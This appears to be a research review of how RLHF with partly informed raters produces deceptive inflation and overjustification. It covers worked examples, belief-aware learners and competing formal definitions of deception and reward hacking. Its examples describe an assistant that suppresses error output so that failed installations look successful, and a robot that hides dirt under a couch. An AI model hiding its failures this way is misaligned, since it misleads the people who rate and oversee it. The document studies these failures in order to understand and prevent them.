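In the bad-luck case, the process reaches an equilibrium immediately, but the policy doesn't improve. Once the rater learns that the policy always goes straight to c, they consider both starts equally likely and value a single ambiguous state at (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2, which is the policy's true value. But passing through b after a start in a still looks worth −4, so retraining changes nothing, and the policy still hides its bad luck every time even though the rater's belief about it is now correct.

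The same process would change the best policy. If the policy always passed through b, an informed rater would take a single ambiguous state as proof that the episode started in b and value it at 1 point. Training would then teach the policy to go straight to c.

The rater could still get the best policy by choosing B strategically, here by assigning a probability below one sixth to starting in b. At 10%, a single ambiguous state looks worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4, so passing through b looks better and RLHF selects the policy that does so.

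No prior over policies could justify this belief. The two starts are equally likely and every start in b produces a single ambiguous state, so a Bayesian rater who sees that state must give b a probability of at least one half. The belief is also almost entirely false under the resulting policy, because a single ambiguous state now always means a start in b. The belief that trains the AI well is therefore very different from the one that describes it well. To find the belief that trains it well, somebody would have to know the best policy in advance, and the raters would then have to answer against their own judgment.

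### When no pattern of answers helps

In Example D.4, Lang and colleagues drop the belief and the Boltzmann model and let the rater answer in any way that depends only on what the rater sees. Even this would fail in the example's task.

In the two-room flat, the example's three actions could be leaving the living room dirty, sweeping the dirt under the couch, and cleaning the room. Leaving or hiding the dirt is worth 0 points, and a clean room is worth 10. Cleaning fails one time in ten and leaves the room visibly dirty. The owner sees the same bare floor whether the robot hid the dirt or removed it.

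Cleaning is worth 9 points on average, but no pattern of answers from the owner makes it score higher than both other actions. Naive RLHF learns one score for a bare floor and another for a dirty one. If the bare floor scores higher, the robot learns to hide the dirt, because hiding it produces a bare floor every time and cleaning does so only nine times in ten. If the dirty floor scores higher, the robot learns to leave the dirt. If the scores are equal, all three actions tie and the robot learns to clean only by chance.

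Lang and colleagues use this example to show that a different model of human choice would not always lead to better results, because the problem here is what the owner can see rather than how they reason. But the example depends on hiding being more reliable than cleaning. If the robot left visible dirt in two out of ten attempts to hide it, cleaning would produce a bare floor more often than hiding would, and an owner who simply preferred bare floors would get a robot that cleans.

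### Choices that are not Boltzmann-rational

Lang and colleagues say that the Boltzmann assumption is false in practice. They cite, among other evidence, research on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They defend the assumption as optimistic because they expect problems with real raters to be at least as bad. Emmons told Filan that they need it in addition to limited sight because what raters can see determines which facts they consider, while the Boltzmann model describes the noise in how they judge those facts.

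Filan was not sure that how often someone makes mistakes reveals exactly how much they prefer one thing to another. He suggested that raters could provide the same information by comparing gambles, such as choosing between a guaranteed result and an even chance of a better or a worse one.

The Boltzmann model is a generous assumption because it lets the learning system infer the size of every gap in value from the rater's choices. Suppose an owner sees everything on three evenings worth 3, 2 and 0 points, but picks the better of any two 73% of the time, however large the gap. If the owner compares each pair equally often, naive RLHF learns evenly spaced scores, with the middle evening halfway between the others. The middle evening then has the same expected score as a coin toss between the other two, although the coin toss is actually worth half a point less on average.

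If RLHF selects the coin toss, it has chosen a worse policy without deceptive inflation or overjustification, because the owner judged every evening correctly and E+ and E− are zero throughout. The theorem rules out this outcome only because it assumes that RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

Part of the prediction holds without the Boltzmann model. When nothing depends on chance, only the ranking of the trajectories matters. Suppose the rater picks the better-looking of two trajectories more than half the time, and never becomes less reliable as the gap in how good they look grows. If the rater compares every pair equally often, the best-looking trajectory still gets the highest score, and RLHF selects it.

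### Many raters, and raters who change

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values. They justify this by pointing to cases where raters follow a written policy, such as a constitution or a model specification. Such a policy may bring raters' values closer together, but two people following it may still disagree about what a silent log means.

Even if every rater is Boltzmann-rational, the group may not be. In the CUDA example, suppose all raters give a silent log a 50% chance of hiding a failure, but they differ in how much they mind concealment. Four in five set the penalty r at 3, and the fifth, who runs a hospital's computers, sets it at 25. A silent log then looks 1 point better than a reported failure to most raters and 10 points worse to the fifth. It looks 1.2 points worse on average, but the group still chooses it 58% of the time, because the fifth rater can only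 choose the reported failure, however strongly they object to the silent log. Naive RLHF fitted to this comparison alone would score the silent log 0.34 points higher.

The same person may also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider changes in raters' emotions, attention and self-regulation while they work. These changes average out as the data grow if they are independent and centred on a stable judgment, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

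In one illustration, raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular kind of answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, the learned reward for the answer goes up by about 0.12. The effect on the final model depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Ideal training multiplies the model's odds of giving the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

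Hiring more raters may help less than expected, because people who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the change harder to measure, but not larger.

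These numbers illustrate a hypothesis, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift within a working session, or change among many raters at once after working conditions change. They show that averaging would not remove a lasting shift, but they do not show that such a shift has occurred.

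Lang and colleagues assume a rater without moods, and contrast this with a model by Kausik and colleagues in which an unobserved state, similar to an emotion, affects the rater's choices. If strain changes what a rater believes, the rater makes different estimates from the same log on different days, as in the earlier example of the foggy lens, and RLHF may no longer maximise J_obs. If strain changes only which answers a rater rewards, a policy can score better without its work looking better to the rater, and it may meet the definition of neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification. Leaving out these changes therefore makes RLHF look better than it is, as does assuming that all raters agree.

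### Misunderstanding as a kind of limited sight

No rater could form the belief B as literally defined, because there are too many possible trajectories to consider. If an AI takes 20 steps, and each can succeed or fail without the rater seeing which, more than a million trajectories are possible. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments people form beliefs only about a limited set of features.

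Whether the rater actually formed a belief about what happened matters less than it seems, because the definitions use only the final estimate. Any number between the lowest and highest true returns is an average of true returns under some set of probabilities. A user who thinks only that the installation is "probably worth about 8 points" can therefore be assigned a belief that produces 8. The lack of an actual belief is still a problem when a learning system has to know the belief itself.

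Emmons also hoped that limits on what the rater can see could represent limits on what the rater can understand. He gave Filan the example of a chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its human opponent. The value of a position that the human doesn't examine is like a fact that only the program can see. Emmons added that the paper doesn't treat this kind of limit precisely.

The framework can represent some misunderstandings without the analogy. Suppose a reviewer sees every line of a program but misses a bug and estimates a 90% chance that the program works. B is wrong even though nothing is hidden, so G_obs differs from G. The theorem covers this reviewer as long as they always give the same program the same estimate.

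People are rarely that consistent, because their understanding, unlike a camera's view, depends on time and effort. The reviewer might find the bug the next morning, or after running the program. The assumption of a fixed belief rules this out, which can make RLHF look worse than it is. A reviewer who keeps discovering hidden failures may become suspicious enough to change what the AI learns, sometimes for the better.

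## When the learning system knows what the rater believes

A learning system that had an accurate model of how the rater forms beliefs could learn more from the same comparisons than naive RLHF does. Emmons gave Filan the extreme example of a rater who mistakes red for blue and blue for red. If this rater likes red, they will keep choosing blue things, from which naive RLHF will infer that they like blue, while a system that models the mix-up will infer that they like red.

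Lang and colleagues analyzed this correction for a system that knows the belief B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. The correction removes both failures in the NumPy example, but in the CUDA example the assistant may still learn to hide its errors.

### Undoing the rater's mistakes

Suppose the rater values a red thing at 4 points and a blue thing at 1. The confused rater's belief can be written as a table with a row for each thing they might see and a column for each thing it might actually be.

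| | Probability that it is red | Probability that it is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Shown something red | 0 | 1 |
| Shown something blue | 1 | 0 |

The rater therefore values red things at 1 point and blue things at 4. A system that knows the table can swap the two estimates back.

The system can also reverse milder confusion. In poor light, the rater might give a probability of two thirds to the colour an object appears to be and one third to the other. An object that looks red then seems worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3 points, and one that looks blue seems worth 2. The rater's uncertainty has shrunk the gap between red and blue from 3 points to 1, so the system multiplies the gap by three to recover the original.

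In complete darkness, the rater gives each colour a probability of one half, whatever the actual colour is, so every estimate is 2.5. Every estimate would still be 2.5 if red were worth 5 points and blue 0, so the rater's comparisons can't show which values are correct.

The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that don't affect any of the rater's estimates. For the dark room, it contains every multiple of the change "add 1 to red and subtract 1 from blue". For the confused rater and the rater in poor light, it contains only the change of zero.

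### What the comparisons leave open

The two-room flat also has a kernel. This table is for the owner who is 80% sure that a bare floor means a clean room.

| | Cleaned properly | Dirt under the couch | Mop broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dirty living room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The true returns of 3, 2 and 2 produce estimates of 2.8 and 2, but so would returns of 2, 6 and 2, since 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. Even a system that knows the owner's belief exactly can't determine from these estimates whether the owner prefers a clean room or dirt under the couch.

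The system can also use the fact that returns are sums of rewards for single states, since not every list of returns can arise this way. Let Γ be the table that converts state rewards into returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of all lists of returns that some choice of state rewards would produce. The system can rule out any change to the returns that lies outside im Γ. This doesn't help in the flat, because dirt under the couch is a state of its own and could have any reward.

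Theorem 5.2 combines the two conditions. A return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true one exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in both ker B and im Γ, and c is a constant.

Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. To see why the theorem holds, suppose G and G̃ predict the same choices. As with naive RLHF, the rater's estimates must then be the same up to a constant, so B·G̃ = B·G + c. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves constants unchanged and B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0. This means G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B. It is also in the image of Γ, because G, G̃ and any constant are all sums of state rewards.

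Unlike potential shaping, a change in the ambiguity can alter the best policy.

When observations are deterministic and two trajectories look the same, B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. The system then depends on im Γ to remove the remaining ambiguity. The theorem also covers random observations, provided the system knows what the rater saw each time. With the foggy lens, for example, the system would need a record of which pictures were foggy.

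### Why the NumPy example has no ambiguity

In the NumPy example, the only ambiguous log is the one that shows Python and nothing else. The system can infer the value of NumPy from the other logs. The rater's choices show that trying to install NumPy without Python, and failing, is 1 point worse than doing nothing. Both logs are unambiguous, so 1 point is the true penalty for a failure. The model has a single state for a failed NumPy installation, so the penalty must also be 1 point when Python is present.

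The trusting rater, with p_D = 0.9, rates the silent log 5.5 points higher than a reported failure after Python. One of these points is for not having failed. The other 4.5 must come from the rater's 90% belief that NumPy is installed, so NumPy is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points. For the doubtful rater, with p_D = 0.1, the difference is 1.5 points, so NumPy is again worth (1.5 − 1) / 0.1 = 5 points.

The requirement that both failures have the same reward hindered the naive learner, but here it supplies the missing equation. It is also an assumption about the user, who might mind a failed installation more on a computer that has Python. If the model had a separate state for each failure, the system could no longer calculate the value of stopping, and the ambiguity would return.

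### Why the CUDA example stays ambiguous

In the CUDA example, a successful installation prints the same message with or without the suffix that discards errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two successes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

Suppose the rater thinks a normal success and a success with the suffix are equally likely. Both have a true value of 11 points, but values of 1 for the normal success and 21 for the success with the suffix have the same average. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, a learning system that settled on those values would calculate an expected 8 points for using the suffix and −1.5 for normal logging. It would train the assistant to hide its errors, even with an exact model of the rater's beliefs. An error of just over half a point in each value is enough to make the suffix score higher, if the system overvalues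 the success with the suffix and undervalues the normal one by the same amount.

Emmons described a different pair to Filan, an assistant that never tried and one that failed silently. This pair is also ambiguous, because at p_H = 0.5 the rater values the silent log at −2 points whether stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, as in the example, or stopping is worth −5 and a hidden failure 1.

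The second ambiguity depends on the simplifying assumption that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and one that shows only the drivers. Suppose instead that the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.2 after an empty log and 0.5 after a log with drivers, and so values the two logs at −1.2 and −2 points. We know from the reported failures that the drivers are worth 1 point, so with equal suspicion the rater would have valued the log with drivers 1 point above the empty one, rather than 0.8 points below it. The extra 0.3 of suspicion therefore lowers the rater's valuation by 1.8 points, so a hidden failure is 6 points worse than stopping.

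Emmons explained to Filan that each of the rater's estimates combines several possible outcomes. If the rater always mixes two outcomes in the same ratio, the system can never separate them, but if the ratio varies enough, it can solve for each one.

In another example by Lang and colleagues, the ratio varies with the length of a delay. A robot leaves its owner's sight either to work in the kitchen, which is worth 10 points a moment, or to idle in the hall, which is worth nothing. The owner, who knows the robot's habits, thinks it 20% likely that the robot was working after an absence of one moment, and 50% likely after two. To the owner, the absences therefore look worth 2 and 10 points, and the learning system can recover the values of working and idling from these two numbers.

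The success messages in the CUDA example offer no such variation, because only one log contains them. Changing what the rater sees would be simpler than modelling their beliefs. If the log showed every command as well as its output, all eight trajectories would look different. The rater would see the suffix and notice that the success message was missing, and even naive RLHF would learn the right policy.

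Filan asked whether an AI could instead stop and ask people which outcome they prefer. Emmons thought this might resolve the ambiguity if the AI asked during training and the system used the answers to infer the rewards. Naive RLHF has no mechanism for this. It would only compare how good the trajectories looked, including the one with the question.

### The belief-aware simulations

Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner on both examples. It used the same synthetic rater and fitting procedure as the naive learner, except that its formula for the rater's choices contained the correct B. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

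| Setting | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Tries CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Default settings | Default settings |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Verbose option | Default settings | Default settings |

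The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, but Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second CUDA setting to luck. The return function is ambiguous there too, so several return functions fit the data equally well, and the one the learner ends up with depends on details such as its starting values. Therefore, only the two NumPy results confirm that knowing B is enough.

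Learning the best policy doesn't correct the rater's beliefs. In the second CUDA setting, stopping is the best policy but still looks worse to the rater than the naive assistant's attempt with normal logging. A developer who judged the new method by the rater's approval would conclude that it had made the assistant worse.

When ambiguity remains, knowing the rater's belief can lead the system to a worse choice. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, two of which look the same. Suppose those two are worth 1 point each and the third is worth 2. Naive RLHF values all three correctly and picks the third. If the rater thinks the two lookalikes are equally likely, a belief-aware system might value one at 6 points and the other at −4, which still average 1, and pick the one it overvalues.

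Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when several return functions fit the feedback. Such a learner would need an outside limit on the size of the returns. Any multiple of a change in the ambiguity is also in the ambiguity, so without a limit the possible loss is unbounded.

### Small errors in the assumed belief

No developer will know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers a system that assumes a slightly wrong belief, B + Δ, in a task with no ambiguity. The system chooses the return function G̃ whose estimates under the wrong belief come closest to the rater's real ones. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

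‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1).

The double bars denote length, the square root of the sum of squares. Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a list of returns in im Γ. X is large when B shrinks some list almost to nothing, which means the task is close to ambiguous. The same bound limits the error in the value of any policy, so a small enough error in the belief can cause only a small loss.

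The theorem can require a very small ρ to give a useful bound. For the rater in poor light, X is 9 and Y is 1, so the last factor is 981. The theorem then applies only if ρ is at most about 0.027, and at that value it allows an error 27 times as large as the returns themselves. The actual error can be much smaller. If the system assumes that the rater trusts a colour with probability 0.7 instead of two thirds, ρ is 0.067, which is too large for the theorem. The system then infers a gap of 2.5 points between red and blue instead of 3, but still ranks them correctly.

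In the NumPy example, a system that assumes the rater's optimism is p̂ when it is really p_D infers that NumPy is worth 5p_D / p̂ points. It chooses the default settings over the verbose option as long as this is more than 4, the value of a verbose success. With the trusting rater, this always holds, because 4.5 / p̂ is at least 4.5 for any probability p̂. With the doubtful rater, whose optimism is 0.1, it holds only if p̂ is below 0.125. A system that assumed 0.13 would go back to the verbose option, and the overjustification would return.

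The bound also weakens as tasks get longer, because ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of squared returns over all possible trajectories. If a million trajectories are each worth about 1 point, ‖G‖ is about 1,000, even though any two policies have nearly the same value.

Lang and colleagues mention ways to avoid modelling the rater. Developers could combine many cheap judgments from partial observations with a few expensive ones from full observations. They could also let raters question the AI about what they can't see, but would then have to understand what the AI believes and translate it into human terms.

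### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories, which no real rater could form, with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties the rater cares about. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by a weight for how much the rater likes that feature. The rater's estimate of the return uses the same weights but the feature strengths the rater believes are present. The system knows both sets of strengths and has to infer the weights.

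One example is about writing stories for a child called Alice. Alice cares about four features of a story, and the system knows how strongly each appears in four stories.

| | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

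Only one set of likes fits these scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The system can now value any story whose features it knows. (Lang and Forré assume in their main text that people can give numerical scores, and treat comparisons in an appendix.)

A belief model is complete if the rater's judgments determine the return of every trajectory. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the strengths the rater perceives in the things they judge. Prior knowledge can make up for missing judgments. Without story 3, the system could learn nothing about scariness from Alice's scores. But if it knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, her scores for the other three stories would be enough.

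In another example, a person reviewing code misses a security vulnerability in a valid program. If they notice no vulnerabilities in the other programs they review, their scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, and the inferred return function might even reward programs that have them.

This would be solved if the reviewer noticed a vulnerability in one other program. Suppose they give 4 points for validity and −10 for a vulnerability. They score a valid program with a noticed vulnerability at −6 and the program they misread at 4. A system that knows what they noticed in each program can infer both point values and correct the second score to −6. This works even if the reviewer never finds the second vulnerability, as long as the system knows they missed it.

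Researchers still cannot specify the exact belief model, because nobody has a list of the features a rater uses. Lang and Forré therefore allow a substitute model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true returns and rater's judgments that the true model allows. They prove that a substitute leads to the correct return function if it covers the true model and is also complete. A substitute covers the true model if a linear translation converts its features into the rater's features, both as they are and as the rater perceives them.

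This condition led Lang and Forré to propose building the substitute from foundation models, the large models behind today's AI assistants. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to translate the internal states of language models linearly into features people can interpret. If a person's features can also be read out in this way, an adapted foundation model might cover that person's belief model. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and they call the proposal preliminary and present it as a starting point for experiments.

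Adding features to a model makes it more likely to cover the ones a person uses, but can make completeness harder to achieve, because the larger model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A system that allows for 1,000 independently varying features, with no prior knowledge about their value, needs at least 1,000 judgments that each add new information. The foundation model would also have to represent the rater's mistakes. Detecting the vulnerability helps only if the model can also predict that the reviewer will miss it.

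### When the learner's own view is partial

So far, the AI and the learning system have known the full state of the environment, and only the rater has had a partial view. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that can't see the state. In their motivating case, the hidden state includes a user's goals, beliefs and mood, while the learner sees only surface signals such as text and clicks.

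The learner estimates the hidden state step by step, using a model of how states change and what signals they produce. It has to learn this model from data, so the model is slightly wrong. These errors carry over into the learner's beliefs about the state, then into its description of the trajectories that people compared, and finally into the rewards it infers.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that errors in the beliefs stay bounded if the environment forgets its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the signals that any two states produce. Their condition is

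α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

The expected error in the beliefs is then at most 1 / (1 − α) times a quantity that shrinks as the error in the model shrinks. The multiplier is 2 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.9.

The condition is sufficient but strict. If κ_Φ is 0.5, the next-state probabilities must overlap by more than 60% whatever the current state. The installation examples would fail it, because a command can lead to entirely different states depending on whether the drivers are installed. This makes κ_P zero and α at least 1.

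The final bound on the reward error has a part that shrinks as people make more comparisons, a part that comes from the learner's faulty model, which more comparisons alone don't remove, and a part that comes from a technique for keeping the calculation stable when the data are uninformative. The paper also includes experiments on synthetic data.

In this analysis, the learner is the one with a partial view, so a low reward error doesn't mean that the rater understood what the AI did. A theory for assistants that work with real people would probably have to allow for partial views on both sides, since the user can't see everything on the computer and the assistant can't see what the user wants. Emmons told Filan that he had been thinking about cases in which the person and the AI each see things the other doesn't.

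## Other formal definitions applied to the same behaviour

Lang and colleagues classify hiding a failed CUDA installation as deceptive inflation because it raises both the rater's overestimate and the apparent value of the work. Other researchers define deception by what the AI intends or by what the listener loses, and researchers who study reward hacking compare scores without referring to beliefs. These definitions often give different results for the same assistant, mostly because they compare it with different baselines. Unless stated otherwise, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1. Hiding errors then has a true value of 3 points and an apparent value of 4.5, while both values are 3.5 for normal logging.

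### Deception that requires an intention

A structural causal game is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, and each agent chooses its decisions to maximise its utility. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) uses these games to define deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition: an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

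Belief and intention are both defined here in terms of behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. S intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy, meaning that S would have been willing to choose another policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, but T can't see which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack, which T wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak S gets 1 point if it retreats, because T then attacks, and 2 if it defends, so S always defends. T then holds back, just as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T has a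 false belief whenever S is weak. S also intends T to hold back, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. A weak S therefore deceives T.

In the CUDA example, let φ be "no installation has failed", and suppose the rater chooses between a silent log and a reported failure. For simplicity, suppose they always pick the one that looks better. The silent log looks worth −2 points and the reported failure −4, so the rater picks the silent log. They would also pick it if they knew that nothing had failed, but not if they knew that it hid a failure worth −5. The rater therefore believes φ in this sense, even though they think it only 50% likely. This definition has no degrees of belief, and the rater stops believing φ once they think the silent log is more than 5/6 likely to hide a failure. RLHF stops rewarding the suffix at the same point, because both depend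 on whether the silent log still looks better than a reported failure.

The assistant uses the suffix whether or not the installation will fail, so its behaviour shows no belief in φ. Whether it intends the rater's choice depends on what it would do if that choice were guaranteed. An assistant that learned the suffix from ratings would then have no reason to prefer it, so it passes the test for intention and deceives the rater. If an engineer had written the suffix into every command, the assistant would still use it, so it would neither intend the choice nor deceive the rater. Both assistants would show deceptive inflation under Lang and colleagues' definition.

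The verdict also depends on which decision the rater faces. If they compare the silent log with a successful installation, they prefer the success whatever they think the silence means, so they have no belief about φ that could be false. The same can happen when r = 0, because a hidden failure is then as bad as a reported one, and a rater who knew about it would have no reason to choose differently. Deceptive inflation still occurs when r = 0.

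### Whether deception needs intent

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what counts as deception. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025), critics found the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad because it includes accidents. Some of those critics require an intention to create the false belief. For others, causing or maintaining a false belief is enough, and some also count letting a person go on believing something false.

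One argument for including intent is that it helps predict what an AI will do next. If a developer disables the suffix, an assistant that acts to gain approval may find another way to hide its failures, while the assistant with the suffix written into its commands will not. The argument for leaving intent out is that the rater is equally wrong in both cases and intent is harder to establish. Filan told Emmons that a definition that depended on what the robot knows would need a mathematical account of its knowledge, which is hard to extract from a policy.

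Ward and colleagues define intention through behaviour, so a tester can apply their definition without looking inside the AI, but must know how the AI would have behaved if its actions had had different effects. A finished policy no longer adapts to such changes, so the tester would have to retrain the assistant with approval guaranteed. Testing for deceptive inflation requires only two finished policies and a model of what the rater believes.

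*AI Deception*, a November 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, tries to define deception without referring to intention. It calls a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits, or could benefit, the signaller. The silent log fits this definition if the assistant registers that the installation failed, since the rater's choice then improves the assistant's score. The survey uses the benefit to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content but gains nothing from anyone's response.

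Chen and colleagues' definition still depends on what the AI believes, but it doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose the assistant wrongly thinks that the installation failed, but prints a success message to get a better rating. The user then correctly believes that CUDA works. This is deception under Chen and colleagues' definition, but not under Ward and colleagues', which requires a false belief. E+ is also zero, because the user hasn't overestimated anything.

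The definition also affects how a developer addresses deception. Sahbane and colleagues tested two remedies in a game where T bets on a number that only S can see. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it could gain more by misleading T. Training S as if it could not influence T removed the deception, but also S's incentive to report the number at all. The other remedy checked each candidate policy for deception and kept the last safe policy if the new one failed. With this remedy, S learned to report honestly every time.

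### Deception as a loss to the listener

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, imagine Sam, who is selling a house and chooses which features to describe, and Luca, who has to decide whether to visit it. Checking each statement for truth would not be enough, because Sam can mislead Luca with true statements and can't mention everything. They measure the effect on Luca instead:

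Regret = (reward if Luca acts on his prior beliefs) − (reward if he acts after listening to Sam).

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. This means Sam has deceived Luca if Luca would have received more reward without the conversation. The reward can measure how well the visit turns out for Luca, how accurate his beliefs are, or both. The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the rule that positive regret means deception.

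Users in the CUDA example make no decision after reading the log, so calculating their regret requires adding one. Suppose they can run a repair that subtracts 2 points but recovers 5 if the installation has failed. The repair is worthwhile if they think a failure is more than 40% likely. Now suppose the installation has failed, the assistant has hidden the error, and users think it 30% likely that a silent log hides a failure. They skip the repair and gain nothing.

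The baseline for regret is a user who reads no log. If the user thought a failure 50% likely before opening the log, they would have run the repair without reading it and gained 3 points. The regret is 3, so the assistant was deceptive. If they thought a failure 30% likely, they would have skipped the repair anyway. The regret is then zero and the assistant was neutral, although normal logging would have shown the error and earned the user 3 points. An assistant can therefore hide a failure from a user who wasn't expecting one without counting as deceptive.

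*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) compares the victim's expected reward with a more demanding baseline, the expected reward of an agent that can detect the bluff. A user who knew this assistant's habits would take a silent log as proof of a failure and run the repair. The loss is therefore 3 points whatever the user originally believed.

Definitions based on beliefs and definitions based on rewards can also classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a failure has occurred, and the user thinks it 90% likely before reading the log and 50% likely afterwards. Their belief has moved away from the truth, but they still run the repair and lose nothing. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive various conversations were. In the house-selling scenario, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with regret about the outcome, 0.67 with regret about beliefs and 0.70 with a combination of the two. Beliefs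 also predicted the ratings better than outcomes did in the other two scenarios. These results give some support to Lang and colleagues' decision to define deceptive inflation without requiring a fall in J.

The 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which uses only beliefs. The true state is a list f of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and b₀ and bₙ are the listener's probabilities for those facts before and after the speaker has sent n messages:

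Misalignment = (‖f − bₙ‖ − ‖f − b₀‖) / n.

The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. Suppose the only fact considered is that an installation has failed, and the user initially thought this 50% likely. A silent log that lowers the user's estimate to 30% has a misalignment of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it is misleading. An error message that instead raises the estimate to 100% has a misalignment of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it is informative.

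Abdulhai and colleagues criticise an earlier measure, which they also call deceptive regret, because it records how far a belief moves but not in which direction. It would score the silent log at 0.2 and the honest error message at 0.5. This version differs from the 2024 formula, which gives helpful messages negative scores. In a test on 60 conversations rated by 20 people, belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the ratings, at 0.788, but the measure they criticise was close, at 0.738.

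Belief misalignment requires no information about what the listener values beyond which facts belong on the list. It therefore treats hiding a success the same as hiding a failure, and gives a fact worth 10 points the same weight as a fact worth 1. E+ and E− separate flattering mistakes from unflattering ones and weight both by the return, but calculating them requires the true return function.

### Reward hacking without a believer

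Reward hacking occurs when a policy does well by a proxy but badly by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the CUDA example, J and J_obs are hackable because logging normally gives a higher J but a lower J_obs than hiding errors. These two inequalities are also the conditions of the lemma used to prove the theorem by Lang and colleagues.

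Two reward functions can be hackable even if nobody is mistaken. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would value those two more. This is true even if the owner knows which rooms are clean, because the score leaves out two of them.

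They also proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the robot may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The two-room flat shows how randomness creates a disagreement. To an owner who trusts the robot completely, cleaning the flat and hiding the dirt both look worth 3 points, although hiding is really worth 2. Staying on the charger is worth 0 and looks worth 0. J and J_obs don't rank any two of these policies in opposite orders. But suppose the robot cleans with 90% probability each evening and otherwise stays on its charger. On average, this policy both is and looks worth 2.7 points. Always hiding the dirt looks better, at 3 points, but is worse, at 2, so J and J_obs rank these two policies in opposite orders.

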